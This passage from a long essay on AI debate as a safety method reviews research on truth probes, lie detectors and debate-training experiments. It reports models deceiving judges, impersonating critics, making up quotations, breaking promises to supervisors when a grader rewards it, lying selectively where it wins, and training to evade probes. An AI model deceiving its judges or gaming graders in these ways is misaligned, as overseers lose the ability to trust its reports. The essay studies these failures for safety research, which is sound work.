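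The liar also has to find something to say in place of the truth. A model can use a truth direction to rule out "Paris" as an answer, but not to come up with "Lyon". Finding a false answer takes no extra work when the choice is between yes and no, little when any wrong answer will do, and more when the answer has to survive an opponent's objections.

The step from truth to lie may be small in real models as well. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) reports that a surprisingly small set of layers and attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) was responsible for lying in the models it examined. This finding locates the step but doesn't show how much work a model would need to do to defend the lie in a long debate.

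Ying and colleagues also told models to pretend to be a dishonest person, then showed them true and false statements. They counted the false statements as honest, because these were what the user had asked for. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have scored close to 0, and one that tracked what suited the role would have scored close to 1. Their probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. If playing a role changes what the activations represent, a debater assigned to the false side may produce false statements directly, without first retrieving the truth and reversing it.

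### Models trained to answer falsely

Debate training would reward some false answers, which might damage the truth feature. An honest policy could then no longer use that feature to look up what the model believes with little computation. Nobody has tested this on debaters, but researchers have examined other models trained to say false things.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake only when "Bob" appeared. In one task, models given "Bob" accepted sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62. In another, they judged whether a city was in the Northern Hemisphere by whether it was in the Eastern one.

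The researchers trained probes on "Alice" prompts and tested them on "Bob" prompts. On average, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between false and truthful answers. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on easy questions and tested them on difficult ones. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the "Bob" answers (0.53) to the truth (0.87). Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes matched the false answer instead.

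This is encouraging, because the models still represented the truth while saying something else. But they had to keep representing it because they needed it whenever the prompt said "Alice". Some of the mistakes also require the truth. For example, a model has to work out that 37 + 15 is 52 to give the intended wrong answer, 62. The hemisphere mistake doesn't require the truth, and a debater that could win by exploiting a judge's habits might not require it either. The probes also recovered somewhat less when the researchers retrained all of a model's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones.

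More recent work tests models that learned through rewards to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compared probes trained only on ordinary, compliant answers with probes trained on a mix of compliant and deceptive answers. In the final layer, the first set scored close to 0 on deceptive answers and the second scored 1.000. This held even for a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer falsely in every such test.

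A probe that scores near 0 ranks nearly every pair backward, so reversing its verdicts would recover the truth almost perfectly. In compliant answers, what is true and what the model says are the same, so a probe trained on them can learn to detect either. When the model starts to lie, a probe that learned to detect what the model says will rate the lie as true.

The same paper cites a less reassuring result. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained four models with rewards for answers that a program could check, and did not train against the probe. The probe's average score outside its original subject still fell to 0.376, below chance, with large differences between cases. Ying and colleagues compared the pretrained and finished chat versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and found that their probes' score on lies told to agree with a user dropped from 0.74 to 0.62. Ordinary training can therefore change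 how a model represents truth even if nobody intends it.

Debate training gives a model some incentive to keep track of which claims are true, because a debater that can identify its own false claims can better predict which ones a strong opponent will attack. Self-play also makes the same policy argue both sides. The model will therefore probably retain this information where opponents can expose falsehoods, but winning doesn't depend on it where they can't. Even if the model retains it, training may change where it is represented, so that a probe trained earlier no longer detects it.

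### Catching liars from the inside

The risk that a probe detects the lie would fall only on the liar. In 52 realistic scenarios devised by Pacchiardi and colleagues, the method in *Truth is Universal* detected lies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for a standard linear probe and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

High scores can be misleading, however. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about history perfectly identified lies about geography and science. But every prompt for a lie invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest prompt was a short, direct question, so the probe may only have detected the game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds that truth probes trained on standalone statements can perform poorly on chat conversations.

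Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried training models to report their own lies, without using probes. The researchers identified lies much as the MASK benchmark does. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it included, but only to 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Simply asking the much larger Qwen3-235B whether there had been a lie gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models did better when the question was about "the AI in this conversation" than when it was about themselves.

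In a debate, a trustworthy probe would work a little like the pixel in the cat-and-dog game, because it would give the judge evidence that a debater can't argue away. It could be especially useful against obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination can't expose them, but the lying debater still knows that the conclusion is false, and a probe might show that. But the conclusion would come from a long and hard argument, and truth directions have been weakest on hard questions. The judge would also need a reason to trust the probe on questions that nobody can check.

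Once the probe affects the verdict, training also rewards debaters for fooling it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which monitors that read one token at a time became highly vulnerable, while some that combined information from many tokens remained robust. The choice of probe could therefore determine whether training makes debaters more honest or only better at evading the probe.

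Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a lie detector tests only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. In the vacation debate, Bob can recommend Bali without mentioning the passport. A probe for false statements would not detect the omission, so Alice would still have to raise the problem.

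## What a reward for persuading the judge selects

A debater who leaves out the passport can win without saying anything false. Kovařík and Carey analyzed a simple kind of debate, called feature debate, in which leaving things out is the only way to mislead the judge. This restriction let them prove when the most persuasive answer is also the true one.

### Debates in which nobody can lie

In a feature debate, the world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features, and the question is what value some function *f* of them takes. In the digit game, the features would be pixels.

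1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means "certainly yes".
2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N* of them. A coin toss decides who starts.
3. The judge begins with the right probabilities for every possible world, updates them on what the debaters revealed, and arrives at an estimate *f̂*.
4. A debater who answered *a*₁ against an opponent's *a*₂ receives |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|.

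Neither debater misreports a feature, because the opponent would point it out and the judge could check. But the judge treats the features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that the debaters chose them.

The best answer is whatever the judge will end up believing, so a perfect player chooses its answer solely by predicting the judge's final belief. Sometimes the judge's final estimate depends on who speaks last, and then every answer between the two possible estimates is equally good.

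If the answer depends on at most *N* features, the most persuasive answer is the true one, because either debater can show the judge the truth by revealing all of those features, whatever the opponent does. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems.

*Unfair questions* need more evidence on one side than on the other. Suppose a plant is safe only if all ten of its valves are closed, and the judge thinks each valve is equally likely to be open or closed. All ten are closed, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater uses them to reveal five closed valves. The judge then puts the chance that the plant is safe at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and picks "unsafe", even though the opponent has presented no evidence. The judge's doubt is reasonable, since five unseen valves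 would usually include an open one. But a judge who started with the wrong probabilities could make this kind of mistake all the time.

*Unstable debates* stay undecided until the end. If the question is whether the number of closed valves is even, the judge's estimate stays at 50% until the last valve is known, so the most persuasive answer is 50%, which is never right. If the judge believes that closed valves are rare, each one revealed is a surprise that reverses a confident verdict, so whoever speaks last wins.

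*Distracting evidence* uses up the honest debater's time. The dishonest debater reveals a rare fault that would settle the question unless an equally rare remedy is in place, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the remedy. If the remedy has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a practical test: reverse the order in which the debaters speak and see how much the result changes. If it changes a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test would catch the unstable debate but not the unfair one, where the judge ends up at 3% whoever goes first.

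Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Their strengths then add up, and each debater presents the strongest ones first. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favor of the side it supports. The side arguing for the claim has two facts, worth 3 bits and 1 bit, and the other side has four facts worth 2 bits each. All six facts give 4 − 8 = −4 bits, or odds of 1 to 16, so the claim is about 6% likely. If each debater has time for only two facts, the judge hears 4 bits on each side and stays at 50%. The error comes entirely from evidence that nobody had time to present. A judge who knows how many facts remain can at least put a limit on the error, because none of a debater's remaining facts can be stronger than the last one that debater presented.

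The guarantee is also better when some features matter less than others in a known way. In one version, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before it. The error after *N* rounds is then at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* measures how sharply the answer can change. With *L* = 1, the error is below 0.1% after a hundred rounds.

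The model leaves out much of what makes ordinary debate powerful. In an ordinary debate, the honest debater could say "all ten valves are closed" and challenge the opponent to name an open one, settling the matter in one turn. Repeated halving would answer the question about even numbers, as it did for the prime count. Kovařík and Carey think that such broad claims, and the commitments they create, are probably critical to the success of debate. So these failures matter most for questions where the honest debater has no broad claim that the judge could easily test. An expert whose confidence comes from thousands of similar cases is in roughly this position.

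### Searching for what the judge overrates

The judge in a feature debate reasons correctly about what it sees, but real judges make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in a comment on *Why I'm excited about Debate* (Ngo, 2021) that a strong enough search for high ratings will find those mistakes.

Suppose a system generates many answers and people rate them. Each rating *u* is the answer's real quality *v* plus an error *d*. Choosing the answers with the highest *u* selects for high quality, but also for large errors in the answer's favor. If *v* and *d* are independent and both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on 0, the expected quality of an answer with rating *u* is

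*u* × Var(*v*) / (Var(*v*) + Var(*d*)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Yudkowsky's two examples both set the variance of quality to 1.

| Variance of the error | Rating | Expected quality | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 |

In the second row, most of the rating is error, but the answer is still better than average. As long as the formula holds, choosing answers with even higher ratings gives better answers, though they will be much worse than they look.

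It stops holding when the judge is far less reliable about some answers than about others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the error has a variance of 1 for most answers but 100 for one answer in a thousand. An answer rated 3 is almost certainly an ordinary one, with an expected quality of about 1.5. An answer rated 11 is almost certainly one of the rare ones, with an expected quality of 11/101, or about 0.1, so searching harder for high ratings has made the answers worse.

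Yudkowsky expects human judgment to fail the way early web search did. An early search engine could find omelet recipes by counting how often a page contained the word "omelet", because few pages repeated the word for any other reason. Once people could make money by ranking highly, they filled sales pages with "omelet omelet omelet", and the count stopped being a good guide. He argues that people's ability to recognize bad arguments evolved in response to other people, so a system that searches much harder than a person can should eventually find bad arguments that people accept, perhaps by means nobody would recognize in advance.

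Ngo agreed, and gave this as one reason to want debate. He hopes debate will let people reliably judge more complex arguments. He expects it to fail at some point too, but hopes that by then it will have helped researchers find a better method. He said he had no strong intuition about whether this hope is justified.

In the formula, an opponent who exposes overrated answers reduces the variance of the error. If that variance falls from 10 to 1, the expected quality of an answer rated 3 rises from about 0.27 to 1.5. But the judge also has to rate the opponent's objections, and training selects those for persuasiveness too. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that an AI trained only to object could learn to argue convincingly against almost anything. Its proposed solution needs the further assumption that whenever an objection is bad, someone can explain to the judge why.

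Another commenter on Ngo's post suggested keeping the errors small by having people judge single steps of a mathematical proof without seeing the others. A hard theorem needs more steps than an easy one, but the steps need not be harder to judge. Recursion is meant to do the same for ordinary arguments. It works to the extent that a judge can assess one step without seeing the rest, which was hard to do with the iceberg.

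Ngo also drew some hope from human evolution. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier hold that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and evaluating their arguments, yet people have used it to do science. Yudkowsky replied that winning arguments can't be the whole explanation. The first person to find a new and better kind of argument convincing gains no advantage in persuading others, who don't yet find it convincing. So the ability to recognize good arguments must first have been useful for something else, such as being right. Ngo clarified that he wasn't claiming otherwise, because listeners in this theory do try to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. Debate training also needs another source of good standards, because competition can make debaters better at meeting the judge's standards but doesn't make those standards good.

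### Assigned and chosen sides

Many debate experiments tell each debater which answer to defend. This is convenient because it guarantees a disagreement to judge, but it also changes what training rewards.

Suppose the true side wins 80% of debates. A debater with the false side wins 20% of the time if it argues well, and never if it admits that its answer is false. If the same policy gets the false side in half its debates, it spends half its training learning to defend false answers. It becomes an advocate that makes the best case for any position it receives. It may still know which side is true, and that knowledge may even help it argue, but it gets no reward for saying so.

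Such a policy also never has to choose an answer, so developers who later asked it for an answer without the argument would be asking for something the training never rewarded. They could still run a full debate on each new question, but Barnes pointed out that a single debate is weak evidence.

If debaters choose their own answers, both can be honest, but then they will often agree. In a feature debate, two debaters who give the same answer both receive a reward of zero, and neither learns anything. Developers can ask for new answers until the two differ, or assign one debater to object to the other's answer, as in the Gemini experiment. Either way, when one debater has given the best answer, the other has to argue against it.

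*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that even if developers could perfectly detect lying inside a model, they couldn't simply penalize every lie in zero-sum debate. One debater has to oppose the best answer, and the penalty might stop training from making progress.

The essay proposes a different scoring system that lets a debater concede. A debater gains 1 point for an objection that seems decisive to the judge, loses 2 points if their own argument is refuted, and loses nothing further by conceding. If an objection convinces the judge with probability *a* and the opponent then refutes it with probability *b*, it scores *a* − 2*b* on average. For illustration, a sound objection with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3 gains 0.2, while an unsound one with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6 loses 0.7. This scoring therefore rewards honesty if lies are sufficiently harder to defend than true objections, which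 the essay puts at roughly twice as hard. The essay also notes that some lies are much easier than others, so lying could remain a good strategy in some cases.

### Lying only where it pays

Suppose a debater chooses a side on each of 1,000 questions, and an opponent always argues the other side. The true side wins 70% of the time on 900 ordinary questions, but the false side wins 80% of the time on the 100 exceptions.

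| Policy | Wins on ordinary questions | Wins on exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argue for the falsehood | 270 | 80 | 350 |
| Always argue for the truth | 630 | 20 | 650 |
| Lie only on the exceptions | 630 | 80 | 710 |

A debater that can tell on which questions the judge is likely to prefer a wrong answer, and gives wrong answers on exactly those questions, does better than one that is always honest. Much of the optimism about debate seems to rest on comparing only a debater that is always honest with one that is always dishonest, a comparison honesty would win easily.

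The extra 60 wins depend on recognizing the exceptions. Lying on an exception gains 0.6 wins on average, and lying on an ordinary question loses 0.4. If the debater recognizes a share *h* of the exceptions and mistakes a share *m* of the ordinary questions for exceptions, its gain over constant honesty is

60*h* − 360*m*.

If the debater recognizes half the exceptions and mistakes 5% of the ordinary questions for exceptions, it gains 12 wins. If it mistakes 10% of them, it loses 6. Lying on a question improves its chance of winning only if the question has more than a 40% chance of being an exception. For a question picked at random, that chance is 10%.

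Whether training finds this policy depends partly on how the debater behaves before training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule for predicting how reinforcement learning changes a behavior. Each batch of training reinforces the behavior in proportion to π × *Ā*, where π is how common the behavior already is and *Ā* is how much more reward it earns than average. A related equation predicts the gain in reward. With its constant fitted to a single run, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

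In the example, the result of applying the rule depends heavily on whether the debater can tell the questions apart. Suppose the debater initially argues for the falsehood 5% of the time on every question.

- On an exception, lying wins 80% of the time and the debater's average is 23%, so the push toward lying is 0.05 × 0.57 = 0.0285.
- On an ordinary question, lying wins 30% of the time and the average is 68%, so the push is 0.05 × (−0.38) = −0.019.

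If the debater can't tell the two kinds apart, it gets the average push, weighted by how common each kind is. That average is 0.1 × 0.0285 − 0.9 × 0.019, or about −0.014, so lying declines everywhere, including where it would have increased the reward. If the debater can tell them apart, lying becomes more common on the exceptions and less common on everything else.

A very honest starting model would delay this. If it lied only once in 2,000 debates, the push toward lying on exceptions would be nearly a hundred times weaker. If it never lied, training would have no lies to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms this for a simple simulated policy, in which a trait that no response displays cannot change.

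Defenders of debate can also use the same simulation to answer the complaint that the reward has no term for truth. Traits that correlated with high reward became more common even though the reward function didn't include them. In the example, arguing for the truth correlates with winning, so a general tendency toward truth could spread the same way. But so could anything else that correlates with winning, such as a confident tone.

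According to the simplicity argument, a model will prefer "say what is true" to a more complicated policy, while according to the persuasion argument, it will learn whatever wins. Which policy it learns depends on whether 60 extra wins are enough to make it learn to recognize the exceptions to honesty, and that depends mostly on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. A judge who favors long answers makes the same mistake on every subject, and a debater can learn to exploit it from a few examples. Mistakes with no pattern would be very hard to learn, so the simpler honest policy should survive there. Since even an honest debater has to predict its judge, it will already have learned much of what it needs to recognize the exceptions.

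Lying also loses its advantage on the exceptions if the opponent learns to refute the falsehoods often enough that they win less than half the time. Training is therefore likely to remove the exceptions that an opponent can learn to expose, and leave those it can't, such as obfuscated arguments and weaknesses in the judge that no explanation fixes.

### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn a general habit of working out what its grader wants, and would then not need to learn each kind of exception separately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this habit in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

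They couldn't simply observe the model's behavior, because a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what its grader rewards act alike whenever the two agree. So they made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned, for example, that the grader likes a compact way of writing loops in code and users like the ordinary way. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If *r*₁ is how often the first copy wrote compact loops and *r*₂ is how often the second did, the difference

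*r*₁ − *r*₂

shows how far the model sides with the grader. Comparing two copies rules out the possibility that the documents merely made the model think about compact loops more often.

The average difference in the grader's favor across three such points of coding style grew during training. When the documents put users in conflict with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, with no grader involved, the difference changed comparatively little. The training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

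The researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
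| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would earn reward, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. This is close to what critics of debate predict. If a debater behaved this way, its honesty would depend on what it believed the judge would reward, and would be only about as reliable as the judge.

The researchers checked their method on an open model that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. The model shifted toward the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model with similar training shifted much less, which matched its trainers' view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

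None of these models had trained on debate, and finished products also go through safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported finding no such effect when repeating the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The increase in o3 may depend on something in its training that was missing from Olmo's.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that a model is more likely to learn to think about reward when its training tasks are more varied. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, so the model practices it more often than a skill that helps on only one kind. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a more general account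 that breaks down the change in a trait during training into the separate pressures that cause it. They hope that measuring these pressures will let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

Debate training would be very varied, since the same debaters might argue about medicine, software and history. This variety should favor strategies that work on every subject over tricks that work on only one. Modelling the judge is one such strategy, and so is saying what is true and showing why, as long as the judge is usually right. Questions that the judge predictably gets wrong could favor judge-modelling over honesty, and varied subjects make it more likely that training includes some.

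## What trained and prompted debaters have done in experiments

Most experiments on debate use prompted debaters. Researchers tell an existing language model to argue for an answer and don't change its weights. These experiments can show how well a model argues for something it doesn't believe, but not what it would learn if it were rewarded for winning. Only a few groups have trained language models on debates, most of them in 2026.

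### Arguing for and against a belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) believed before they debated. They asked each model 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. They asked each question five times and took the model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

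Every pair of models debated each of these questions in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the main version, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each pair debated every question twice so that each model argued both sides.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The paper reports this result in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Each model has two ratings, one for arguing for its beliefs and one for arguing against them. In a second version, where the debaters took turns, the gap between the two ratings was fairly small for o3 and Gemini but large for GPT-4o.

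Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. However, the judge's own opinions could explain much of the result. Across the 24 verdicts on each question in the main version, the judge picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. The four debaters also tended to rank moral rules in the same order, and the judge, another language model, probably ranked them similarly. If the judge shared a debater's belief on 80% of questions and ignored the arguments, the debater would win 80% of the time when arguing for its belief and 20% when arguing against it, even if it argued equally well both times.

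The study's other main finding fits this explanation. The researchers showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 more often rated the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this carries over from people to AI. The case for taking a bribe may also need more explaining than the case against. Either way, the models wrote good arguments for things they didn't believe but lost more often when making them, as they would if the judge had already largely decided on an answer.

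In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description to conflict with the model's belief. One described a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side they expected this judge to favor, but they rarely switched without a description. The real judge had been told to be objective, so switching put the models on the side they argued less persuasively. This shows that models will give up their own view to suit a judge even without being trained to debate, though it doesn't reveal a general preference for lying, because they had been told to convince the judge.

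### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study of questions that have correct answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, one assigned the true statement and the other a false one. The judges were language models and 507 people without expertise in the subjects. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

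Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, who argued for one assigned answer and took questions, did not help (accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after). Judges who had read a debate also did better on a related question that the debate had not covered, but this gain could easily have been chance (*p* = 1.0).

This is evidence that true statements have some advantage with human judges. But the liar still won more than four debates in ten, even though the rules put it at an unusual disadvantage by making it argue from a false view of the whole topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. The researchers added this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted toward the true position and only reworded it. A liar who could choose would probably admit that the airliners existed and lie about one regulation,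 which would contradict far fewer facts.

AI judges gained less, partly because they had less to learn. Without an implanted false belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The researchers also had groups of AI judges discuss a question before deciding. In groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the minority with the right answer was more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, so the truth was not reliably more persuasive among AI judges.

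### Critics that are free to agree

An experiment that assigns debaters a side can't show whether a model would tell the truth if it had the choice. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave prompted critics that choice. One model solved a problem in programming, logic or mathematics, and a critic then decided whether to agree with the solution.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight combinations of debaters, judge and subject, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged a set of logic puzzles with only the solver's arguments, it accepted every solution. Adding a critic raised its accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. Further rounds of argument brought almost no further improvement.

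However, the judges seem to have mostly trusted the critic instead of checking its reasons. One Qwen judge had a recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critics helped because they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and nothing rewarded them for misleading it. A judge this trusting would also believe a critic that had learned to lie. A commenter objected that the setup was closer to a grader with an assistant than to an adversarial debate.

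### Proposers improve while critics learn to condemn

In early training experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues report that in 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, giving each debater the wrong one half the time. Training the debaters made the judge more accurate. But the debaters never chose which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would make their answers more truthful.

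In July 2026, another team reported training runs in which one copy of a Qwen model proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems and another copy criticized them. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. It ended between the accuracy the same model reached when trained with the judge alone and the accuracy it reached when rewarded for correct answers.

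The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. It called correct solutions incomplete, said they failed to meet the standard of a proof, and repeated this until the judge agreed. The team called these spurious critiques. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the proposer at first, then attack in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this but did not prevent it.

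The published runs used a single random seed, so the exact gains mean little. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning to work within that limit.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, on which the model still had a lot of room to improve. They compared three ways of rewarding the same Gemini model and measured its accuracy on problems outside the training set.

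| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| A check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

Relying on a judge lowered the solver's accuracy from 77.3% to 72.6%. Adding a critic raised it to 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the loss. This is a gain of only two points, but it grew as training continued. The solver's accuracy fell as it learned to fool the judge, unless it was trained with a critic, in which case its accuracy stayed near its highest level. This matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

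Without a critic, the solver also learned to deceive the judge openly. One problem asked how many orders were possible for the letters a secretary had left to type after lunch. The solver wrongly answered 128 and filled its solution with remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow it easily, although there was no critic. The judge accepted the solution.

The correct answer is 704. The solver wrongly assumed that letter 9 always arrives right after lunch. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 may be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 subsets. If *k* of these letters are left, letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any of *k* + 1 points in the afternoon. That makes *k* + 2 orders for each subset, for a total of 704.

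By 60% of the way through training, the solver impersonated the judge or the critic in nearly all of its answers. It did not learn to do this when it faced a real critic, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. This result is better evidence about honesty than the accuracy figures, because it concerns false statements that served only to win over the judge.

The critic changed in the opposite direction. It was instructed to be an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections were fair, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the difference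 in instructions.

The critic behaved much worse in front of a weaker judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, but the solver used its reply to make its own accusations in capital letters.

All these results depended on the critic's word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated. A short limit also makes it harder for an honest critic to explain a subtle mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an honest debater would beat a liar in an unrestricted argument.

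### Training a model that has been told to lie

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and make sure the final answer was wrong. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily. In one case it wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. At its best, it was about as accurate as a solver with normal instructions.

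This is the most direct evidence so far for the training claim. The model was told to deceive the judge, but training still led it to correct answers, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. The result didn't depend on the critic, since the same thing happened when the judge worked alone. A written instruction is also easy to unlearn, and a model that had already learned to deceive might keep doing so. The researchers left that case for later work.

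The same training did not make a dishonest critic honest. A critic told to mislead the weaker judge kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training.

Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the critics' behavior. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too random for the critic to learn from.

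The way different skills carried over to new problems also gives reason for caution about the training claim. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the solver that learned from correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the solver that learned from the judge had less trouble earning reward on them. The researchers suggest that a judge makes the same mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. If so, a solver could pick up a habit of fooling the judge on a few problems where that is easy and carry it over to the rest.

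### Picking the best of many arguments

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that takes less compute to find out which part of debate is responsible for its effects. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as the judge, then scored every pair. Choosing the solution that the judge scores highest roughly imitates training the proposer, and choosing the critique that lowers a solution's score the most imitates training the critic.

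The amount of selection is easy to control. Suppose the 50 solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (50) by the judge's score. If the researchers draw *n* of them at random, allowing repeats, and keep the best, the chance of ending up with the one ranked *r* is

(*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*.

With *n* = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. With *n* = 10, the top solution's chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

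On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique fixed this, but using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. The same was true for grid puzzles and formal proofs. Most of the benefit of debate came from having a critic at all, and making the critic better at winning produced no detectable gain.

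A follow-up comment on the work reported that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking out the most damaging critique usually added little. In these experiments, then, an opponent that had learned nothing did about as well as a skilled one. This is a problem for the usual argument for debate, that lies fail because the opponent becomes skilled at exposing them.

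Still, the result is weak evidence against training critics. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as selection increased. The critics could not reason before writing and were told not to concede. An ordinary critic may also stop being enough once the proposer learns to beat it. In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. Selecting the best of ten solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, which could explain why the results differ.

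One of the group's examples shows that a critique can win by getting one small case right. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point on a tree. In the smallest case with two branches, the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points. It reaches one end in a single step, then needs 4 more on average to reach the other end, so the correct average is 5, but the formula gives 6.

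The weaker critique gave 6 as the right answer, which would mean that the formula passed the test. The judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. The stronger critique gave 4 as the right answer, which would mean that the formula failed, and the score dropped to 0. The formula was wrong and this case did refute it, but the right answer was not 4 either. The judge, which could answer only yes or no without reasoning first, did not penalize the mistake. In training, the stronger critique would have earned the full reward.

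### Training a prover and an estimator

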